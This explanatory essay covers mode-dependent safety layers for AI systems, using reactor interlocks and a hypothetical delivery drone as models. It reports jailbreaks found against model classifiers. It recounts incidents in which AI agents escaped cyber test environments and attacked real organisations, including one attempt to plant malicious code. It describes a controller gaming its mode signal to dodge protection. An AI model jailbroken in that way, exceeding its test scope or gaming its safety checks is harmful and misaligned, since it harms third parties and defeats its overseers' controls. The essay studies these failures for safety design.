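| Fable 5 | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts without a harmless response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection, no standing instructions | 0.01% | 3.06% |
| Claude.ai | 0.49% | 1.49% |

On Claude.ai, the model follows standing instructions from Anthropic, which are probably the main reason it refused more harmless prompts and helped with fewer harmful ones. But the classifier settings may also differ between the two products, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

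In its launch announcement, Anthropic gives a much higher figure for interventions. It says that Fable 5's new safeguards act in less than 5% of sessions on average, and admits that it set them conservatively to release the model sooner. The figures are compatible because a session can contain many requests, the new safeguards cover more subjects, and a request that Opus 4.8 answers instead probably does not count as refused. The session figure is the better measure of how often the safety layer intervenes, although it includes both needed and unneeded interventions.

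In a test of software exploitation, Fable 5's cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. With an agent, this delay matters as much as the detection rate, because the agent may have changed files or contacted other computers before the classifiers flag it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested the Fable 5 safeguards and found a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the agent through several harmful steps, but it could not reliably get it to complete a long task. By 5 June, a public competition against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 had received about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks that worked on individual tasks and none that worked on all of them. Anthropic notes that the contestants couldn't fully automate their attacks.

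OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and claims in its safety overview that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Because this claim is relative, it does not show how often users meet a false refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

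Developers measured nearly all of these rates on their own systems, and each counted something different. None of the rates measures refusals that follow the developer's rules but prevent no harm, such as when a classifier stops a security engineer who is testing her own company's software. Similarly, the NRC's category of valid actuations does not separate those that prevented harm from those that did not.

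### One model under different safeguards

The security engineer's problem has led developers to vary safeguards by user. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and other subjects, and gives Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to OpenAI's account of Astra's release, the company gives the most advanced cyber functions first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

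A classifier can monitor activity without blocking it. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, Anthropic sorted cyber activity into prohibited uses, high-risk uses with some legitimate purpose, and uses that are often harmless. According to *Section 3*, a summary of that model's system card, the classifiers monitored all three but did not block vetted users. Similarly, a reactor channel in bypass can still show that it would have tripped. Monitoring without blocking prevents harm only if somebody acts on it in time.

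Developers can also base an exception on the task. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Claude Opus 5 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs. People usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule should avoid many false refusals without vetting users, though it will still block some defenders and let through attacks on software whose source code is public.

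Vetting a user resembles giving an operator the key to a bypass switch. Vetting establishes who the user is and what they said they wanted, but their purpose may change, or someone else may take over the account. Task-based rules respond to the current request, but they depend on a classifier to recognise the task correctly.

Users also need to know when a safeguard has acted. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic first planned to make Fable 5 quietly less effective at helping to build competing large models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. With the hidden version, a user doing legitimate work could have mistaken a false intervention for a poor answer and had no reason to report it.

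### Tests with the classifiers switched off

Before releasing a model, developers and outside evaluators need to know what it could help an attacker do if it had no safeguards. Cyber classifiers would interfere because they flag almost every exploitation test, so evaluators switch them off, as operators block a reactor's low-pressure injection during a planned cooldown. The bypass is safe only if the test cannot reach real computers or something else keeps the agent within bounds.

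On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the causes.

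Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew about the connection. The models had their ordinary safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for public release.

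The false instruction also weakened the models' own judgement, so they treated real computers as part of the exercise. Only one of the three models stopped after concluding that its target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic believes its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. This is plausible given how often they flag such tests, but nobody outside the company had yet confirmed it.

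According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff at the UK institute deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and connected a cyber test to the internet so that agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs in late July, agents went beyond the test and took actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

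AISI identified several causes. Nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task seem impossible by the intended route. The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider it as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have allowed an earlier response.

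| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Assumed absent, present by mistake | Intended |
| Developers' classifiers | Off, as planned | Off, as planned |
| How the incident came to light | Review of old records, about three months after the earliest case | Security alert, after three days |
| Main corrections | Closer checks on test environments and suppliers, and continuous monitoring of test records | Limits on where agents can connect, and monitoring that can block actions during a run |

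The two tests needed different protection. Anthropic's depended on isolation that nobody had verified. An automatic check for an outside connection, before and during each run, could have stopped the test as soon as it found one. The same check would have been useless at AISI, where the connection was intended. AISI needed to limit which computers the agents could reach and what they could do there.

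Switching the ordinary cyber classifiers back on would have been a poor solution for either test. Stopping a model at signs of an attack is reasonable in public use, but in these tests attacking was the assigned task. A useful monitor would have checked whether the target belonged to the exercise. Violations would also be much more common among the runs it monitored than attacks are in public use. About 8% of the AISI runs went out of bounds, so if a monitor caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, about 99% of its stops would be correct.

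Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. Besides making technical changes, it concluded that instructions should state clearly which systems are in scope. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk evaluations. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

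## Choosing when a learned controller's safety layers should be active

The classifiers that keep the public from using a language model for cyberattacks obstructed the security tests of 2026, and evaluators who switched them off had no suitable protection to replace them. Reactor designers handle this kind of conflict with operating modes and interlocks, and developers of learned controllers might do the same. Several groups have worked out parts of this approach, but nobody appears to have tried all of it on a learned controller.

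### A hazard analysis of a neural network in flight

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. Three layers protect the wingman. A safety filter keeps it away from the lead aircraft and inside the test range. A separate monitor disconnects the network if quantities such as speed or angle of attack exceed their limits. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

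The analysts considered how each command that passes between parts of the system could be unsafe. A command may come in the wrong situation, fail to come when needed, come too early or late, or last for the wrong length of time. This method treats an unneeded intervention as itself a hazard. For example, sensor noise near a limit could make the monitor hand control to the pilot when nothing is wrong, which would end the test early and lose data. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to activate only when necessary and advise designers to set acceptable rates for both missed detections and false alarms, but they do not propose values.

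Switching protection back on can also be hazardous. If the crew turns the filter off and the aircraft drifts too close to the lead aircraft, the filter may have no safe command to give when they turn it on again. The control panel therefore has to check for this and warn the crew before they do. If the selector that passes commands to the aircraft fails, or receives nothing from the filter, it defaults to the safety pilot.

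That default is sound because the pilot is trained, the test takes place in daylight and good weather, and other traffic stays away. The analysis also assumes the crew will notice any departure from the planned conditions. Most learned controllers have no such person as a backup, so their designers need to rely more on interlocks.

### From a list of modes to an interlock

Plant practice suggests the following procedure:

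1. List the operating modes and the transitions between them.
2. For each safety layer, state the hazard, the demand and the conditions in which the layer's action is itself safe.
3. Mark the layer as required, optional or blocked in each mode.
4. Choose permissives that the learned controller cannot set.
5. Restore protection automatically when a permissive ends.
6. Set limits for missed demands and for unneeded interventions.
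7. Record every intervention by whether its signal was valid and whether it was needed.

A hypothetical delivery drone, with figures made up for illustration, shows how these steps might work and where they get difficult. A neural network flies the drone. A separate safety layer predicts the drone's path and makes it climb if it is about to hit the ground.

The drone takes off, cruises, hovers while it lowers a package on a cable, and lands. It also needs a mode for emergency descent, because its battery may fail far from a landing pad. Designers easily overlook unplanned modes like this one. The emergency logic at Davis-Besse had no signal for refuelling, and the Airbus designers had not allowed for an aircraft rolling fast on one leg of its landing gear.

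The hazard for the pull-up layer is a collision with the ground. A demand is a descent that will end in a collision unless something other than the network intervenes. The pull-up is safe only if the air above is clear, the battery can supply the power and the cable is not caught on anything. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial on runtime assurance lists similar conditions for the F-16's Auto GCAS, which must not pull up during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or at too high an angle of attack.

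ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) uses "coverage" to mean the set of conditions in which a system's monitor can detect a problem and its recovery function can deal with it. A pull-up layer that detects a hover on low battery but lacks the power to climb has no coverage in that condition.

The designer can then fill in a table like the ones in a reactor's technical specifications. The table includes two other layers, one that slows the drone if it descends too fast for its height and a geofence that keeps it inside permitted airspace. "Required" means the drone may not fly in that mode without the layer. "Optional" means the operator may leave the layer on, but the safety case does not depend on it.

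| Layer | Take-off | Cruise | Package delivery | Landing | Emergency descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pull-up | Optional | Required | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Descent-speed limit | Optional | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Geofence | Required | Required | Required | Required | Optional |

The geofence is optional in an emergency because the nearest clear ground may lie outside it.

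The permissive for blocking the pull-up during landing could require the drone to be inside a landing zone approved by a human dispatcher, less than 30 m above the ground, and descending at less than 4 m/s. A navigation unit separate from the network would supply the measurements. F3269-21 supports this separation. Under its definitions, the safety components may not directly use or trust data that lack sufficient evidence of reliability. An "input manager" must first validate such data and check their consistency.

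*Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (2020) models a working example of the same idea, the safety system of the MASCOT 6 robot. The robot's operator holds a pair of master arms linked to a second pair. If the second pair moves autonomously, the master arms move too and could hurt the operator. The speed limit in autonomous mode is therefore half the limit in hands-on mode. A foot pedal sets the mode, so the robot's controller cannot raise its own speed limit.

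When any condition of the drone's permissive is no longer met, the logic restores the pull-up, as IEEE 603 requires for a reactor. If the drone can accelerate upward at 3 m/s² after a delay of half a second, it needs about 5 m to stop a descent of 4 m/s. So if the network lets the drone drop too fast during a landing, the speed condition restores the pull-up in time to stop the descent, except in the last few metres. Without that condition, the drone could enter the landing zone at 15 m/s with the pull-up blocked, and it would need 45 m to stop.

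An emergency descent outside an approved zone does not meet the landing permissive, so the pull-up would interrupt it. Emergency descent needs its own permissive, such as a low reading from the battery's separate monitor or a command from the operator.

### Comparing the harm on each side

To choose between "required" and "blocked", a designer can compare the harm the layer prevents in a mode with the harm it does there. Let D be the rate of demands, p the probability that the layer detects a demand in time, H the harm it then averts, U the rate of unneeded interventions and C the harm done by each. The layer should stay active if

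D × p × H > U × C.

For the drone's pull-up layer, with harm in arbitrary units, the comparison is as follows.

| | Cruise | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per hour (D) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Detection probability (p) | 95% | 95% |
| Harm averted per detected demand (H) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unneeded interventions per hour (U) | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Harm per unneeded intervention (C) | 5 | 5 |
| Harm averted per hour | 0.095 | 0.0095 |
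| Harm done per hour | 0.005 | 2.5 |

The layer should stay active in cruise, where it prevents 19 times as much harm as it causes. The designer should block it during landing, because there it causes about 260 times as much harm as it prevents. If a landing takes one minute, 0.5 unneeded interventions an hour works out to one in every 120 landings. Keeping the pull-up active during landing would be worthwhile only if that rate fell to about one in every 32,000 landings.

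However, blocking the pull-up does not make landing safe. The drone misses 5% of demands in cruise, where the layer is active, and every demand in landing, where it is blocked. That is 5 missed demands per million hours in cruise and 10 in landing. The rule only compares two options for one layer, so the procedure also needs a separate limit on missed demands to determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the limit were 6 per million hours, the drone would meet it in cruise but not in landing.

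The descent-speed limit can replace the blocked layer during landing. Suppose it catches 80% of the demands in landing and needlessly slows the drone once in 100 hours of landing, with a harm of 0.1 units each time. Per hour of landing, it then prevents 0.008 units of harm and causes 0.001. It also cuts missed demands to 2 per million hours. A blocked layer should therefore usually have a replacement suited to the mode. For example, when a reactor's low-pressure signal is blocked, high containment pressure still triggers injection.

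The designer must count only the demands that no other layer would handle, or the same prevented crash will be counted twice. The designer must also put the harms on one scale, which means weighing a broken package against an injured pedestrian. The operator who chooses the figures may not be the person who gets hurt.

The acceptable rate of unneeded interventions depends on how people react to them as well as on the direct harm they cause. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift door, which does little harm by reopening without need because the passenger can take the stairs. But one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. A 1995 study examined when pilots themselves chose to pull up, and engineers concluded from it that an automatic pull-up with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance. Developers of other safety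 layers could run similar studies, though a drone has no pilot to ask and its customers may notice only late deliveries.

### Recording interventions by validity and need

The drone's log should record the mode, the measurements and the layer that acted, followed by separate judgements of whether the signal was true and whether the action was needed. As in a plant, the remedy for a needless action depends on its cause. If a faulty height sensor triggered a needless pull-up, the drone needs a better sensor, but if the mode logic missed an emergency descent, it needs a better permissive.

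Engineers can judge whether an actuation was needed as they do for a safety filter, by repeating the run in simulation with the layer off. They should also record when a blocked layer would have acted. In Have Raider, an earlier American flight test, an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft only recorded when it would have started a manoeuvre, while a safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions. A drone operator could use the same method to measure how often unneeded pull-ups would occur during landing, without interrupting any landings.

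*LabGuard* (2026) shows why the second judgement matters. It reports that monitors for simulated laboratory robots intervened at a rate of 0.5% or less across the tasks, and takes this as confirmation that they do not introduce spurious interventions. The low rate limits how often unneeded interventions could have occurred, but some or all of the interventions could still have been unneeded. In the main tests, the safety layer itself also logged the violations, so the results could omit a demand it failed to recognise.

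### The cost of misreading the mode

So far the drone's logic has always known its mode. If it mistakes cruise for landing, it blocks the pull-up and loses a net benefit of 0.09 units an hour. If it mistakes landing for cruise, it leaves the pull-up active and causes a net harm of 2.49 units an hour. When q is the probability that the drone is really landing, the pull-up should stay active only if

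(1 − q) × 0.09 > q × 2.49.

This holds while q is below 3.5%. With these figures, the logic should block the pull-up if there is even a slight chance that the drone is landing. This is the opposite of the plant rule, which keeps protection on unless the permissive clearly holds.

That result depends on demands being no more common when the mode is uncertain. Suppose a navigation fault confuses the mode logic and also makes a crash in cruise 100 times as likely, but leaves the landing figures unchanged. The net benefit of the pull-up in cruise rises to about 9.5 units an hour, and the pull-up should stay active until the probability of landing reaches 79%. A designer who set the threshold from ordinary flights would remove protection during the faults it was meant for. The plant rule looks better once the link between mode uncertainty and demands is included.

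*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a simpler way to settle conflicting signals. Its autonomous racing car has normal, degraded and emergency-stop modes, and adopts the most cautious mode that any of three checks triggers. This works when modes can be ranked by caution, but the drone's modes can't be, because climbing is cautious in cruise and disruptive in landing.

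When the mode is uncertain, a better response is an action that is tolerable in both modes. The drone could slow down and hover while it takes more measurements, if the battery lasts and the cable is free. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a graded response of this kind. As uncertainty grows, the system first tightens the permitted operating conditions, then blocks individual actions, and finally hands control to a safe controller. An aircraft that cannot hover, or a car in fast traffic, may have no action that is tolerable in both modes.

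### Standards and guidance for learned systems

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls ASTM standard F3269-21 and its 2017 predecessor the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The standard was written with drones in mind, and its appendices use a ground collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot as examples. It allows the threshold at which the monitor acts to change during operation, provided the designer determines the threshold in advance, and it allows the monitor to return control to the learned function once that function behaves acceptably. Both provisions leave room for mode-dependent protection. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026.

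Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three kinds of monitor and test them on software that finds the runway during landing. The first checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. The second rejects inputs unlike the training data, and the third checks the model's outputs or internal states for abnormal behaviour. The first is the best candidate for a permissive, because it can use measurements that do not come from the model.

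The conditions under which a controller is permitted to operate can include non-physical ones, such as the time of day. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, gives the example of a robot that can steer through a crowded hospital corridor but may not enter it at certain hours. Outside the permitted domain, the guarantees of the later safety layers no longer hold. A clock and a map are enough to detect whether the robot is outside that domain, and its controller doesn't need access to either.

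For industrial equipment, the main international document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, as in the drone. The report's successor, TS 22440, will provide requirements, guidance and worked examples. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and the 2024 report was still current in August. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's page on the requirements, they are for use with existing functional safety standards. If so, a conventional layer around a learned controller in a chemical plant would probably still need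 a maximum spurious trip rate under IEC 61511.

Nuclear regulators have said less about when a safety layer should be active. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. These cover topics such as system architecture, human factors and safety cases, but are too general to use for deciding when a particular layer should be active.

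### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

A reactor passes through its modes one at a time because people designed and operate it that way. A language-model agent may read an email, change a program and make a payment within a minute, and the model may have no separate internal mode for each task. The agent's modes can instead be defined by what it is able to affect. The software around the agent controls which files, accounts and network connections it can use, and can switch on safety layers when it grants access to them. An agent that can only read files would need fewer layers than one that can send money.

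This reply fails when the same access serves harmless and harmful purposes. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions through the same kind of account, and measuring the system's state can't distinguish them. A classifier then has to evaluate each request, which leads to some false refusals.

A second difficulty is that a learned model that estimates the mode may fail together with the controller. Wang and colleagues warn that systems that predict and evaluate actions using shared representations and data are open to common-mode failure. Suppose the mode estimate for the drone in cruise is wrong 1% of the time. If its errors are independent of the controller's, they wrongly block the pull-up during about 1 demand per million hours. If a tenth of the demands have a cause that also corrupts the mode estimate, the figure rises to about 11, more than twice the number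 of demands the layer misses when active.

Separate sensors and simple measurements reduce this risk, as different makes of transmitter do in a plant, but they are not always available. A drone's height sensor cannot distinguish an empty landing pad from one with a child on it, so the drone needs a camera and a learned model to interpret the picture. A second model trained on different data would help, but its errors may not be independent of the first model's. When no action is safe in both modes, the problem has no fully satisfactory solution.

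The rates are also hard to measure. Hobbs and colleagues note in their hazard analysis that conventional verification of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The decision rule requires much less, because we only need to know which side is larger. Unneeded interventions are usually common enough to count, and the estimate of the demand rate can be rough. For the drone, the pull-up should stay on in cruise even if the demand rate is a tenth of the estimate, and off in landing even if it is 100 times the estimate.

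Detection is harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the pull-up catches at least 95% of demands, the operator would need 59 demands in a row without a miss. Collecting these would take 590,000 hours of cruising at the assumed rate, which a fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year, could complete in about seven months. In landing, the same evidence for a replacement layer would take 5.9 million hours, or about 350 million one-minute landings. Simulations can supply more demands, but only of the kinds people think to simulate. Retraining the network may change how often it creates demands, so the operator would need to recheck the old figures.

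For the worst misuse of language models, nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the demand rate. Developers can calculate how common attacks would have to be to justify a given number of false refusals, but they can't establish whether attacks are that common, so they can't use the rule to decide whether to keep the layer active. Anthropic keeps it active and caps its false refusals, which is a reasonable policy but rests on a judgement about how bad the harm could be.

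Finally, a learned controller or its user may benefit from changing the mode signal. A network rewarded for fast deliveries might learn in training to take shortcuts through landing zones, where the pull-up never interrupts it. It could do this without falsifying any measurement, by actually flying low and slowly in a landing zone. The block could also require a person to act, as blocking a reactor's start-up trips does. For example, the drone's dispatcher could approve one landing zone for one delivery, for a few minutes. Developers can also penalise time spent with protection blocked, though the network may find another way to benefit from the block.

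People are harder to guard against because they can lie about the mode. An agent should not relax its safeguards because a message claims that the user is a security tester or that the agent is in a simulation. The system should determine the mode from verified accounts and the actual state of the network connection. But no permissive can measure intention, even for a vetted user, so developers have to limit what each mode unlocks and keep monitoring the activity they no longer block.
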